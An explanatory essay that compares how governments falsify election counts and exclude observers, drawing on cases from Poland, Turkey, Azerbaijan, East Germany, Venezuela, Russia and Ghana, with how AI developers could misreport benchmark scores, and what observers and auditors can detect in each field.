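# Election Fraud and AI Evaluation Fraud: Falsified Results, Excluded Observers and Defeated Auditors

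## What are the parts of an election count and of an AI evaluation?

Election fraud is illegal interference with an election that raises one side's share of the vote or lowers another's. Some of it happens before anyone votes, and some happens afterwards, while officials sort the ballots, add them up and announce a total. An AI evaluation is a test in which somebody gives an AI system a set of inputs and scores the outputs. Developers (the companies or groups that build the systems) quote the scores when they release a new model, and researchers, customers and governments read them as a measure of what it can do. Both procedures combine many small judgements into one figure, and the people who make those judgements sometimes have a stake in the figure. Whether the known ways of stealing a count, and the known defences against them, also work on a test score depends on the steps that produce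 each number.

### From the ballot box to the national total

An election commission is the body that runs voting and counting, at one polling station or for a whole country. When the polls close, the station's commission first records how many voters received a ballot paper, how many papers nobody used and how many voters spoiled and handed back. It then opens the box and counts the papers inside. The box should not hold more ballots than the number of voters who received one, according to the *Handbook for the Observation of Election Administration* from ODIHR, the election-monitoring office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. Suppose a station began the day with 600 papers and has 180 unused and 5 spoiled. It should find at most 415 in the box. If it finds 430, at least 15 extra ballots need to be explained before anyone determines who won.

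A ballot can still be valid if the voter's cross strays outside the printed square. ODIHR's rule is that a ballot showing the voter's intended choice is valid, unless it carries a mark that could reveal who cast it. A party's representative may still object. Under ACE's *Procedures for Vote Counting at Voting Stations*, part of an online encyclopaedia of election practice, officials set a challenged ballot aside and the counting official rules on it. A dispute that the station can't settle goes to a higher body.

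If the ballot paper is accepted, officials add it to a candidate's pile and count it toward that candidate's total. They enter the totals on the tally sheet, the signed record of one polling station's count. The Commonwealth Secretariat's *Good Commonwealth Electoral Practice* asks party agents to sign any correct tally they have witnessed, or give written reasons for refusing, and to take a copy. Another copy is posted at the polling station straight away. These copies provide much of the procedure's protection against fraud, because the other parties hold signed evidence of the original result if anyone later alters it.

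The sheet then goes to a district office, which adds up the results from its stations and sends the totals to the national commission. ACE wants observers to be able to trace a single station's figures through every stage and find them unchanged, unless a recount or an arithmetical correction explains the difference. This only works if the commission publishes results station by station, because observers can't check their copies of a station's sheet against a national total. The commission announces preliminary results and declares final ones after the deadline for challenges. Complaints often go to the commission itself and then, on appeal, to a court. If a challenge succeeds, the remedy is a corrected result or a repeat vote in the stations concerned, though ODIHR accepts that a repeat may be unnecessary if too few votes are at stake to change who gets the seat.

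Observers are people who are allowed to watch voting and counting but don't run them. Parties, citizens' groups and international bodies send them. In the handbook for its own missions, the European Union (2025) asks host governments for unimpeded access to every stage of the election, freedom of movement and freedom to publish findings. It may stay away or withdraw if any of these is missing. Its observers report what they saw, but they don't interfere in the election or validate the result.

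### From one test question to a published score

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which people use to compare AI systems. One well-known example, GPQA-Diamond, has 198 difficult science questions with four possible answers each. Testers add instructions to each question before giving it to a model, and they do not all run the test the same way. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently of developers, compares four public code libraries. Each library worded the instructions differently, and their default settings for randomness ranged from 0 to 1. These choices matter little on GPQA-Diamond. One model scored between 74% and 80% across the variations, and with only 198 questions, a score in that range has a standard error of about 3 points.

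The wording is part of the harness, the software around a model during a test, which sets its tools, memory and number of attempts. The harness is simple for a multiple-choice question but much more complex when the model works as an agent, reading files, running commands and reacting to the results over many steps. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that the model Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a programming benchmark, in a standardised harness, and 55.4% in Claude Code, the developer's own product. The same model's scores differed by 9.5 points, while the advances that papers present as meaningful are often 2 to 4 points.

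The model then produces its output, and a grader decides whether it counts as correct. The grader may be a person, a program or another AI model. For GPQA-Diamond, it is usually a program that searches the reply for a letter from A to D. A model that writes "the second option" may therefore have a right answer marked wrong, a problem similar to the stray cross on the ballot. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, the grader runs the project's own tests. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a solution passes only if it fixes the failing tests without breaking existing ones.

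Free-prose answers are harder to grade, and testers often use a second AI model to judge them. *Towards Evaluation Engineering* (2026), a study of harnesses in actual use, reports that 61.4% of them include a step for preparing such a judge. Small changes to a grader can change a score, and *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) criticizes papers for describing their grader informally without naming the version. Two implementations of "the same" grader can then disagree on borderline answers.

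Developers have more freedom in adding up evaluation results than officials have in adding up votes. A model's replies vary from run to run, so testers often give it each item several times. If a model has a 75% chance of solving each item in a benchmark on any attempt, and the attempts are independent, its average score is 75%. Its chance of solving an item at least once in three attempts is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%, and its chance of solving it all three times is 0.75³, or about 42%. Anthropic recommends measuring the chance of at least one success where one is enough, and the chance of succeeding every time where users need consistency. All three figures are honest if the developer says which one it is reporting.

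AI evaluation has no settled habit of reconciliation, either. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure difficulties. Readers who know that the run was partial can allow for it. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* uses the term "silent subsetting" for reporting a partial run as a full one.

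Finally, the score goes into a results table, which may be in the developer's release announcement or on a leaderboard kept by the benchmark's creators. Outside organisations such as Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis run some of their own tests after a model is released, but *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* points out that their results aren't the most cited.

### The roles side by side

| Role | Election count | AI evaluation |
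|---|---|---|
| Voter | A citizen with a right to have the ballot counted | No clear counterpart: the tested system is the thing the score measures |
| Who writes the rules | The legislature; the central election commission fills gaps by regulation | The benchmark's creators write the items and the scoring rule; whoever runs the test picks the harness and settings |
| Who handles the record | Station commission, then district and national commissions | Whoever runs the harness, often the developer |
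| Who counts | Counting officials, in front of party agents | The grader, then a script that combines the marks |
| Who watches | Observers from parties, citizens' groups and international bodies | As a rule no outsider during a developer's own run; others may rerun the test later |
| Who announces | The election commission | The developer, the benchmark's creators or an outside tester |
| Who hears complaints | The election commission, then a court | No fixed body; critics publish their own results, and a leaderboard's keepers may correct an entry |

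An organisation that reports its own score can fill four of the roles in these rows: it can choose the harness, keep the logs, run the grader and announce the score. That isn't evidence of cheating. Election commissions also combine several of the roles, and in some countries a government ministry houses the central commission and issues its regulations. The larger difference is that in an election, rivals watch the count and a judge can later hear complaints.

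### Fraud, error and training towards the test

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes the rules that financial auditors follow in many countries. Its *ISA 240 (Revised)* (2025) distinguishes fraud from error by intent, and defines fraud as an intentional act that uses deception to obtain an unjust or illegal advantage. *Assessing Electoral Fraud in New Democracies* (Vickery and Shein, 2012) draws much the same distinction for elections. If officials deliberately leave the indelible ink out of the kits for certain polling stations so that one party's supporters can vote twice, they have probably committed fraud. If badly trained staff forget to ink people's fingers, the same abuse is possible, but the staff may be guilty only of malpractice, a form of negligence.

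Evaluation fraud, by analogy with election fraud, is deliberate misreporting or manipulation of a test of an AI system. For example, a company would commit fraud if its model solved 61 of 100 items and a manager deleted 15 of the failures from the log, then announced a score of 72% (61 out of 85) on the full benchmark.

Suppose instead that the connection to the model drops during eight of the items, the harness marks the empty replies as wrong, and nobody notices before the company publishes 61%. That is an error, and it hurts the company. When Epoch AI ran open models through various hosting services, some replies were cut off, some requests were refused, and one service didn't receive the setting for how much reasoning the model should do. Even a large gap between two honest-looking scores can come from settings. Epoch AI measured about 55% on GPQA Diamond for a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet,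 while Anthropic claimed 65%, and Epoch AI attributed the difference to how each side ran the test. The gap doesn't look typical, since Epoch AI reported in a later post that developers' scores on this benchmark match independent runs.

Training towards the test can make a score a worse guide to the ability it's supposed to measure, even when nobody falsifies anything. Suppose the invented company commissions thousands of practice problems in the style of the benchmark and trains its model on them. The score climbs to 80% and the company reports it accurately, but customers with slightly different problems see hardly any improvement. Epoch AI sees a related risk in customising the harness for each model, since developers can end up tuning to the benchmark. Training towards the test becomes fraud when someone lies about it, for example by training on the actual answers and telling the public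 that the model never saw them.

An inflated score of 72% looks the same whichever of these routes led to it, so a charge of fraud needs other evidence, such as an altered log, an internal message or an admission. A person who intends to deceive can also prepare the record for inspection, and the IAASB warns that procedures that are good at catching error may fail to catch fraud.

### When is the comparison sound?

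For a comparison between an election tactic and one in AI evaluation to be useful, the point of control, the motive and the means of detection should all match. A resemblance alone, such as that between a voided ballot and a dropped test item, may teach us nothing. The point of control and the motive are close to opportunity and incentive, two of what the IAASB calls fraud risk factors. Its remaining factor, an attitude that lets people justify the act to themselves, is left out because outsiders can hardly compare it. Detection is included because a safeguard from one field works in the other only if it would catch the same thing there.

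The point of control matches when the would-be cheat controls the same step in both procedures. An official who voids ballots decides what enters the total, so the counterpart in an AI evaluation is whoever controls the grader or the list of scored items. Someone who only writes the prompts is a poor match. Voter intimidation has no counterpart because an AI evaluation has no voters.

The motives correspond less closely. An official who falsifies a count wants a particular side to hold office, while a developer wants customers, investment and prestige. Both gain from a better number, but an election has a threshold, so a few hundred votes can decide the winner or make no difference. The benefits of a higher benchmark score increase gradually, and a company can do well in second place. The temptation to cheat is therefore probably distributed differently.

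Election counts and AI evaluations differ most in how fraud is detected. In an election, opponents compare their copies of the tally sheets with the published figures, or run a parallel vote tabulation, an independent total computed from the tally sheets of a random sample of polling stations. Nobody can repeat an election day, whereas anyone with the items, the harness and access to the same model can rerun a benchmark, though a rerun can miss small falsifications. When Epoch AI compared developers' GPQA scores with its own, it used a statistical test at the 5% level, with standard errors of around 2 to 3 points. On a two-sided test, a claimed score would have to differ from Epoch AI's by roughly 4 to 6 points to stand out, and an innocent difference in settings could still explain the gap.

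The manager who deleted 15 failures meets the criterion for control and, more or less, the one for motive. Whether the deletion can be detected depends on what the company publishes. Outsiders could find the missing 15 from item-by-item results but not from an average alone, much as a party can find an altered tally sheet from station-by-station results.

### What an audit covers besides scores

In both elections and AI, auditing covers more than recounting. The best-known election audit checks whether equipment tallied the votes correctly. One version, the risk-limiting audit, checks a random sample of ballots by hand and has a known minimum chance of correcting the result if the reported winner is wrong. Audits also include reviews of voter registration, staff training, the chain of custody, and how officials issued and accounted for ballots, according to an MIT Election Lab paper on election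 auditing.

A third-party auditor of AI is a person or body outside the developer that examines its systems or safety practices and reports on them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) divides the job into verification, which checks whether a particular claim is true (how much computing power went into training, for example), and evaluation, which measures the systems and the organisation against standards. The paper calls for audits to cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the system, information security, and harms from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence. It also calls for auditors to examine the whole company, because a model can do damage inside it without ever going on sale. A developer could report every benchmark score correctly and still fail such an audit, for instance because too many employees can copy the model.

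This takes evidence that no benchmark supplies: training records, the inner workings of the model, minutes of safety decisions, and interviews with staff. Running a benchmark usually requires only black-box access, the ability to send inputs to a system and read its outputs. Brundage and colleagues found that most outside evaluators had only this access as of December 2025. Several of them work for organisations that test AI systems, so they have an interest in the demand for audits, though the finding is unflattering to their own field. They propose four levels of assurance and place the best existing practice at the lowest. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the audited company only at the highest level, and they judge the top two levels not yet feasible, technically or organisationally.

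## How do governments falsify a count and shut out observers?

A count leaves behind candidate lists, ballots, the commission's signatures, tally sheets and a national total. A government that wants a different result has to change at least one of these records or keep other people from seeing it. Poland's communists did nearly all of this between June 1946 and January 1947, and most of their methods have since appeared elsewhere.

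### Deciding what counts as valid

At Yalta in February 1945, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States agreed that Poland would soon hold free elections. The communist Polish Workers' Party feared the result and delayed the vote. Its main rival was the Polish Peasants' Party, led by Stanisław Mikołajczyk, a former prime minister of the government in exile. *Rigged elections* (Institute of National Remembrance, 2021) reports that before the vote the authorities arrested nearly 2,000 of the Peasants' Party's activists and supporters, including over 150 candidates, and that the communists murdered about 150 people. In *The Ambassador in Poland (Lane) to the Polish Minister for Foreign Affairs* (1947), the US ambassador warned the government that a free election was unlikely unless the repression stopped at once.

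Voters frightened by arrests still have a choice at the polling station, unless the authorities have struck out a candidate list. Siedziako (2022), in *A Polish Invention or a Copy of the Soviet Model?*, records that the authorities voided ten of the Peasants' Party's lists in the areas where it had most support. (The article's English text has "electoral rolls", but candidate lists must be meant.) This affected some 5.3 million people, or 22% of the population, which is consistent with ten of the country's 52 constituencies. Voters in this election put a ready-printed card into an envelope, so where the party had no list, it had no valid card. The counting officials could follow every rule and still produce the result the government wanted.

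The election law gave officials a similar power over voters. *Spory wokół projektów ordynacji wyborczej do Sejmu Ustawodawczego w 1946 r* (Stępień, 1997), a study of the disputes over that law, describes a clause that barred people with links to underground organisations from voting. Stanisław Wójcik of the Peasants' Party objected that only a court should be able to take away someone's vote. He lost, and the communists used the clause extensively.

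The rules on which ballots are valid can also change after people have voted. On 16 April 2017 Turkey held a referendum on replacing its parliamentary system with an executive presidency. Under Turkish law, a ballot was invalid without the stamp of the local ballot box committee, which linked it to that polling station. An unstamped ballot might be a genuine one that an official forgot to stamp or an extra one that somebody smuggled in, and nobody can tell which once it is in the box.

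The Supreme Board of Elections, Turkey's national commission, dropped the requirement that day at the request of the governing AKP. OSCE/ODIHR's *Republic of Turkey, Constitutional Referendum, 16 April 2017* (2017) reports that the board sent the instruction to lower boards by text message after some stations had started counting. One district board received it 25 minutes into the count, and a provincial board reported receiving no instructions. The board that counted the votes of 1.3 million people abroad refused to apply the new rule. The same defect could therefore void a ballot in one place but not in another.

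"Yes" won by 51.41% to 48.59%. The national board couldn't say how many unstamped ballots it had let in, and the opposition CHP alleged that there might be over a million. Turkey had a little over 58 million registered voters, so the gap was at most about 1.65 million votes. Suppose 1.2 million ballots had no stamp and 70% of them were for "Yes". Voiding them all would have narrowed the gap by 480,000, far too few to reverse the result at any plausible turnout. The unstamped ballots could only have been decisive if there were many more of them or almost all were for "Yes". The stations' result forms can't settle the matter, because they had no formulas for cross-checking the figures and gave no reasons for invalid votes.

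The board's chairman, Sadi Güven, defended the decision in Hürriyet Daily News' *Ballots and envelopes are valid*. He said that there were precedents, that the board had acted before any results entered the system, and that members of both the AKP and the CHP had been present at almost all stations and signed the reports. ODIHR's mission was small and didn't observe the voting systematically, but its observers were mostly positive about the counting they saw. The evidence shows that the board broke the law during a count, but it doesn't establish fraud, because nobody has documented an intent to let in false ballots. Parliament later changed the law to allow the practice. OSCE/ODIHR's *Turkey, Early Presidential and Parliamentary Elections, 24 June 2018* (2018) lists the validation of unstamped ballots among several amendments that weakened safeguards.

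### Staffing the commissions

In Poland, the Workers' Party made sure it controlled the choice of all four people who ran each polling station and filled in its tally sheet. The official election calendar, Dziennik Ustaw's *O przeprowadzeniu wyborów do Sejmu Ustawodawczego* (1946), sets out how they were appointed. The presidium of the provisional parliament chose a General Election Commissioner from among senior judges, on the prime minister's proposal. The Commissioner named the chairs of the constituency commissions, who named the chairs at the polling stations. Provincial councils picked the other three members at both levels. According to Stępień, the Workers' Party trusted the Commissioner and controlled the councils.

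Mikołajczyk complained that the government was keeping his party off the commissions. The Polish president, Bolesław Bierut, replied that the law didn't exclude any democratic party, according to a January 1947 press report in the newspaper archive Papers Past. The text of the law supported him, and even reserved one seat on the State Electoral Commission for each of the six parliamentary groups. But no party had a reserved seat in the polling stations, where the ballots were.

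The Peasants' Party had foreseen this. While parliament was drafting the law, its deputies asked for party delegates on the commissions, a guaranteed place for party agents at the count, a certified copy of the station's record for each agent, and publication of every station's result. The majority voted all of this down. Zenon Kliszko, who managed the bill for the Workers' Party, argued that no electoral law in the world made the presence of agents compulsory and that the real purpose of the amendment was to cast suspicion on the law. On 13 September 1946, nine days before parliament passed the law that created the commissions, he told his party's secretariat that their membership was already settled.

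The opposition won one small safeguard, a rule that the chairman show each ballot to the people present after reading it out. That helps only if one of those people is independent, and Siedziako found that the Ministry of Public Security had recruited almost half of all commission members. Aron Palkin, a Soviet colonel whose department specialised in forging documents, wrote in a report to Stalin that where the Peasants' Party had no agent, the commission would prepare two versions of its record, one without figures, and three members of the Workers' Party would fill in the blanks.

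The official result gave the communist-led bloc 80.1% and the Peasants' Party 10.3%. Palkin told Stalin that the bloc's real share was about 50%. Mikołajczyk said that 60 to 70% of eligible voters supported his party. Neither figure comes from a verifiable count. Palkin's report also gives the bloc 70% in the countryside, which is odd because a peasants' party should be strongest there. Siedziako accepts that the true national result is unknown, since only figures for individual constituencies have emerged.

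In 1997 Stępień was more sceptical that officials had falsified the figures. He thought the election dishonest because of the arrests and the voided lists, but he argued that nobody had found serious documents to prove falsification and that the charge rested on complaints from the losing party. Palkin's report considerably weakens this argument, since it is hard to see why a Soviet officer would describe an imaginary fraud to Stalin. The size of the fraud remains as uncertain as Stępień said.

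Even a hand-picked commission can include people who refuse to cooperate. In Azerbaijan's presidential election of 15 October 2003, Ilham Aliyev was running to succeed his father, and the government had packed the commissions in his favour. Police arrested commission members who would not sign the results from their precincts, so signatures obtained under that threat are not evidence of an honest count.

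Signatures also mattered in Turkey, where the national board treated the question of unstamped ballots as settled because party members had signed the polling stations' forms. There's no evidence that anyone forced them to sign. Local boards had rejected more than 170 polling-station chairs nominated by opposition parties, although the national board generally sided with parties that complained about such rejections in the southeast. The board's argument is weak because the forms had no line for unstamped ballots, so members who signed them hadn't agreed to any particular number of those ballots.

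### Changing the totals on the way up

When opponents are watching at the polling station, it is easier to change the figures after the figures have left the station. Polish officials did this in the referendum of 30 June 1946, which the communists called to delay the election. Opposition representatives sat on some of the lowest-level commissions, so the forgers fabricated the stations' records in the district offices. According to the Russian historian Nikita Petrov, whom Siedziako cites, visiting Soviet officers counterfeited 6,000 station reports and forged about 40,000 signatures.

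According to the published result, 66% of voters said "yes" to abolishing the Senate, but the figure officials sent privately to Bierut was 26.9%. The historian Andrzej Paczkowski found the private figures in the archives many years later. Stępień thought one faction of the party might have drawn them up to use against another, but he still treated them as the sort of evidence that was missing for 1947.

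East Germany's constitution allowed citizens to watch the count. In the local elections of 7 May 1989, voters could only accept or reject a single list of candidates from an alliance that the ruling Socialist Unity Party controlled. To reject the list, they had to cross out every name. Civil rights groups sent hundreds of people to as many as 1,000 polling stations to record the "No" votes, which they later added up. The secret police watched these observers but did not intervene.

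The activists estimated that about 10% of voters had rejected the list and about 10% of the electorate had stayed at home. The government announced 1.15% "No" votes and a turnout of 98.77%. In Weißensee, a district of Berlin, the activists found only 83% in favour.

The activists didn't choose their stations at random. They may well have gone where discontent was strongest, so their 10% is a poor estimate for the whole country. But a partial count can expose fraud without being representative. Suppose activists watch 40 of a town's 60 stations and count 1,500 "No" votes, and the town then announces a total of 900. The other 20 stations could only have added to the 1,500, so the announced total must be wrong.

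Church leaders and others filed complaints, which the authorities rejected as unfounded, and the secret police opened defamation investigations against the complainants. Activists smuggled the evidence to West German media, whose broadcasts reached viewers in the East and set off protests. After the fall of the Berlin Wall, prosecutors opened at least 20 cases of election fraud, and courts gave suspended sentences to six people, including local mayors and high-ranking party officials.

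In Venezuela, the opposition could check the count using the government's own printouts. Voting machines give each voter a paper receipt to check. After the polls close, each machine prints several copies of the station's tally sheet, and party agents take copies away. Officials then count the paper receipts by hand, in public, at a selection of stations. The Carter Center's *Observation of the 2024 Presidential Election in Venezuela* (2025) reports that party agents received their copies at all seven stations its observers watched close on 28 July 2024.

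Shortly after midnight, the National Electoral Council announced that President Nicolás Maduro had won with 51.2%, against 44.2% for Edmundo González, with 80% of the votes counted. It published no results by polling station. The council blamed a cyberattack, without giving evidence, and cancelled three audits that could have tested the claim. Meanwhile, the opposition was putting its agents' copies of the tally sheets online. They showed González with 67.1% and Maduro with 30.4%. In *The records confirm that Edmundo Gonzalez obtained 70% of the votes*, Jennie Lincoln, who led the Carter Center's mission, told the journalist Chamorro that her team had reviewed 24,533 sheets, 81.7% of the total, and that there was no evidence of a hack.

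The government called the sheets forgeries, again without evidence. The Carter Center checked the data, examined several physical copies as well as the online ones, and found all the security features that the machines print. The sheets also show turnout of 60%, close to the council's figure of 59%.

The opposition decided what to publish, so the missing 18.3% of sheets deserve some suspicion, but they can't account for the official result. If those stations had an average number of votes and every vote went to Maduro, González would still have won by about 55% to 43%.

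Maduro asked the supreme court to review the election. The court said a forensic examination had confirmed his victory, but it allowed no opposition or independent observers and published no evidence. A United Nations panel that Venezuela had also invited found that the electoral council's handling of the results did not meet basic transparency standards, according to the Curaçao Chronicle's *UN and Carter Center condemn lack of transparency*. The Carter Center's final report refers to the "apparent falsification of the outcome".

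### Keeping observers out

In East Germany and Venezuela, the evidence came from people who were present when officials counted the votes. A government that plans to change the figures therefore has good reason to let fewer people attend the count, and it can often do so through rules that look routine.

In Poland in 1947, party agents needed a certificate of good character from the security office, a requirement that disqualified many of them. Kliszko had assured parliament that three articles of the election law guaranteed the agents' role. Stępień looked them up and found that one set out when officials could remove an agent, while the other two provided only that agents "may" attend. The majority also rejected the Peasants' Party's request that officials call a substitute whenever they removed an agent for disturbing the peace.

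In 2024, Venezuela's electoral council began requiring party agents to be registered to vote at the station they were watching. It also opened 1,762 new voting centres. According to the opposition and election experts, most were in strongholds of the ruling party, where the opposition would have trouble finding a registered voter willing to act as its agent. At least 175 of the new centres were in government offices that hand out social benefits. The council said that more centres made voting easier and that any party could ask for one. The new centres had about 540,000 registered voters, only 2.5% of the national roll, so the plan was much too small if the aim was to stop the opposition from collecting tally sheets.

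Turkey's law made no provision for citizen or international observers, so their access depended on the election board. For the 2017 referendum, the board accredited 63 people from ODIHR and the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe but turned down two Turkish groups, the Human Rights Association and the Association for Monitoring Equal Rights. After the failed coup of 2016, the state had dissolved 1,583 civil society organisations, including at least three that had supported observation at earlier elections. Some volunteers got in as party observers, and others stayed in the polling station as voters, with identity cards they had made themselves. Even some accredited ODIHR observers were refused access or had it limited, often by people who weren't members of the station's committee.

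Azerbaijan barred nongovernmental organisations from monitoring the 2003 election. It admitted a large international mission, and ODIHR's observers could watch voting and counting at the stations they visited. But it kept the final tabulation from them, so they couldn't trace those counts into the national result.

The observers also disagreed with one another. The day after the vote, the OSCE's *Joint statement on presidential election in Azerbaijan* (2003) called the voting "generally well administered in most polling stations", but noted irregularities in the counting and tabulation and said the overall process fell short of international standards. The 188 observers from the Institute for Democracy in Eastern Europe, about a third of the mission, thought this much too mild and issued a formal dissent. Caucasian Knot's *IDEE's observers about presidential elections in Azerbaijan* reports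 that they had followed the election in all 124 constituencies and close to 1,000 precincts. A month later, the final report, summarised by the OSCE (2003), concluded that the election had failed to meet international standards and blamed a lack of political commitment.

None of this establishes who won. The official result was 76.84% for Aliyev and 13.97% for Isa Gambar, but the opposition claimed that Gambar had won. Observers who had not seen the tabulation couldn't judge either claim. Without a second set of figures, outsiders can only run statistical tests on whatever numbers the government chooses to publish.

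Before sending its mission to Venezuela, the Carter Center had tried to guard against this by signing an agreement with the electoral council that promised free observation and full access. Its 17 experts and observers worked without much trouble until election night, when they asked for the detailed results and didn't get them. The Center withdrew the mission two days after the vote, citing security and the missing results.

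### Which record each tactic attacks

These tactics affect the records of an election in different ways. Voiding a list or changing the rule on stamps alters which ballots count, so the tally sheet can still be accurate. A packed commission produces a false tally sheet with genuine signatures. Rewriting the totals leaves the polling station's own record intact but replaces its figures at a higher level of the count. Excluding observers prevents anyone except officials from having a copy of the record, though it leaves the official record unchanged.

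| Vote | Official figure | Other figure | Source of the other figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, June 1946: "yes" to the three questions | 66.2%, 75.0%, 88.8% | 26.9%, 42.0%, 66.9% | Private report to Bierut, found in the archives |
| Poland, January 1947: communist-led bloc | 80.1% | About 50% | Palkin's report to Stalin |
| East Germany, May 1989: "No" votes | 1.15% | About 10% | Activists at up to 1,000 stations |
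| Azerbaijan, October 2003: Aliyev | 76.84% | None | Observers did not see the final tabulation |
| Turkey, April 2017: unstamped ballots | Never given | Possibly over a million | Allegation by the CHP |
| Venezuela, July 2024: Maduro and González | 51.2% and 44.2% | 30.4% and 67.1% | Party agents' tally sheets from 81.7% of stations |

The best evidence of fraud comes from East Germany and Venezuela, where people outside the government had their own records of the count. In Azerbaijan, nobody outside the government had a full set of figures, and the competing claims about who won were never proven. In Turkey, even the electoral board apparently had no record of how many ballots its decision affected.

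Poland's referendum is a partial exception, because the Workers' Party itself kept an honest count to learn where it was unpopular. Historians eventually found that count, but too late to help the voters. Its survival was also lucky, since no such national count has turned up for the election seven months later. A copy held outside the government is available while people can still act on it. East German activists had their figures within days, and Venezuela's opposition began publishing on election night.

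The proof did not overturn either result at the time. East German courts dealt with the fraud only after the Wall fell, and Venezuela's presidential inauguration went ahead on 10 January 2025. The Venezuelan tally sheets contradict the national total, but the electoral council still hadn't released any station's results when the Carter Center published its final report. Nobody outside the council can say which stations' figures it changed, or whether it calculated the announced percentages from station results at all.

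## Do observers reduce fraud, and how do governments get around them?

Governments go to some trouble to keep observers out, which suggests that observers make fraud harder. The size of this effect is difficult to measure because observers tend to go to places that are easy to reach or where they expect trouble, and these stations already differ from the rest. If a ruling party does worse where observers were present, the observers may have prevented some fraud, or they may just have gone to opposition neighbourhoods. Political scientists avoid this problem by choosing the observers' stations at random. With enough stations, those with and without observers should be alike on average in everything else.

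### The Moscow experiment

During Russia's parliamentary (State Duma) election on 4 December 2011, Ruben Enikolopov and four co-authors worked with Citizen Observer, a group that sent volunteers to 156 of Moscow's 3,164 ordinary polling stations. According to Princeton University's *Field experiment finds significant electoral fraud in Moscow* (2013), the organisers kept the list secret from officials and from the volunteers themselves until the last possible moment. A co-author's slides, *2011 Russian legislative elections* (2012), say the researchers chose the first station in each district and then every 25th one after it. This was a systematic sample, not a random draw, but it stopped volunteers from picking the stations they suspected.

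United Russia, the ruling party, officially won 46.6% of the vote in Moscow. The experiment showed that observers cut its share by 10.8 percentage points. The researchers concluded that fraud had given the party at least 635,000 votes in the city. They call this a lower bound because the calculation treats the observed stations as free of fraud, and many plainly weren't. Observers reported serious violations at 43 of the observed stations and couldn't get a copy of the official count at another 38. Of the 430 volunteers in a follow-up survey who had reached their stations, officials had ejected 103 before the count was over.

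United Russia got 24.4% at the 77 stations where observers reported no major violation and 43.1% at 41 stations where observers failed to prevent fraud, according to the slides. The first figure is close to the 27.5% an exit poll gave the party in Moscow, but it may not be the honest result for the whole city. The experiment didn't randomize which stations were clean, and officials may have cheated less in districts where the party was unpopular anyway. Only the 10.8-point difference is supported by the experimental design.

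United Russia would have lost its parliamentary majority if its national vote share had been 5 percentage points lower. The effect measured in Moscow was twice that size, but the experiment doesn't show what happened outside the city.

### Why some observers made less difference

Another experiment on the same election covered cities outside Moscow and found much smaller effects. In *Election observer effects*, Buzin, Brondum and Robertson (2016) randomly assigned 768 observers to polling stations in 21 Russian cities. The effects on turnout and United Russia's vote were small. Eltsova, in *Election Observation as an Institutional Factor*, puts the differences at about 3 points for the party and 4 for turnout, neither statistically significant.

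Eltsova suggests that the observers' legal powers may explain the gap. Buzin's team were accredited as newspaper correspondents, which let them stay in the room and film. Citizen Observer's volunteers probably had formal observer status, so they could also inspect the voter list and demand a certified copy of the result. This is plausible, but the two experiments also covered different cities, and neither varied the observers' powers.

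Eltsova tested the idea with data from St Petersburg in 2021, comparing 299 stations that had no independent observers with 195 that had independent members on the commission. Inflated turnout is a common sign of ballot stuffing, and turnout was lower at the stations with independent members. This association was stronger for full voting members than for advisory ones, except for votes cast at home, where it was stronger for advisory members. The members were not assigned at random, so although Eltsova matched the stations on earlier results and other features, the stations may still have differed in ways the data didn't capture.

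USAID (2022) found a similarly mixed record for Golos, a Russian observer group. It found little evidence that Golos observers prevented ballot stuffing in the Duma or presidential elections, but United Russia's share of the vote in the Duma election was lower where they were present.

Elsewhere, too, the effect of observers depends on who is watching and whether the government cares. Eltsova cites Susan Hyde's finding that Armenia's incumbent did about 6 points worse at stations that international observers visited, even though the visits were brief and many observers didn't speak the language. In Mozambique, local observers who stayed all day reduced violations, while visiting international observers had no overall effect on fraud. In Azerbaijan, violations continued in front of trained local observers.

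### Broken machines in Ghana

Ghana has competitive elections and two main parties of roughly equal strength, and activists from both have been implicated in fraud. For the general election of December 2012, the electoral commission sent a fingerprint reader to each of the 26,000 polling stations to stop people from voting twice. *Biometric Identification Machine Failure and Electoral Fraud* (Golden, Ofosu and Sonnet, 2021) reports an experiment run with CODEO, a coalition of Ghanaian observer groups. The experiment placed observers at 1,292 randomly chosen stations in four of the ten regions and collected the same information from 1,000 stations without them. The machines broke down at 17% of the stations with an observer and at about a third of those without one.

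Golden and colleagues think people sabotaged some of the machines. A party's representative in the station could steal the spare batteries or leave the machine in the sun until it overheated. If staff then switched to paper lists, people could vote under other names, or somebody could slip extra ballots into the box during the confusion. Consistent with this explanation, breakdowns were more common in closely fought constituencies, and stations with a breakdown had more ballot stuffing.

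But some of the breakdowns may have been accidental. The temporary staff had too little training and didn't always change the batteries every five hours as instructed. Having a uniformed observer nearby may have made officials more likely to remember. The experiment shows that observers made breakdowns less likely, but not that anyone caused breakdowns on purpose.

The researchers also had to collect data differently at the comparison stations, because keeping someone there all day would have turned them into observed stations. Instead, they sent interviewers after the polls closed to question the party agents. Agents recalling a long day seem more likely to forget a breakdown than to invent one, which would make the observers' effect look smaller than it was. The measure of ballot stuffing avoids this problem because both observers and interviewers could watch the public count. Stations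 without an observer were about twice as likely to have more ballots in the box than people who had voted.

None of this shows which party gained. If both cheated, their extra votes may have partly cancelled out, so a large amount of fraud could have left the presidential result unchanged.

### Moving fraud to places without observers

A party that finds an observer at one place can drive its supporters to the next. Places without observers then receive extra fraud, so simply comparing them with observed places makes observers look more effective than they were. *Deterring or Displacing Electoral Irregularities*, by Ichino and Schündeln, reports an earlier Ghanaian experiment designed to measure this movement.

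Ichino and Schündeln studied voter registration in August 2008. The electoral commission expected about 800,000 new voters but registered nearly 2 million. Some had only lost their cards and registered again by mistake, but both parties were also bringing people in by the busload. The researchers randomised twice, first assigning 13 constituencies to have observers and 26 to have none, then choosing about a quarter of the electoral areas within the 13 for unannounced visits. This let them compare areas with an observer, areas near one, and areas far from any.

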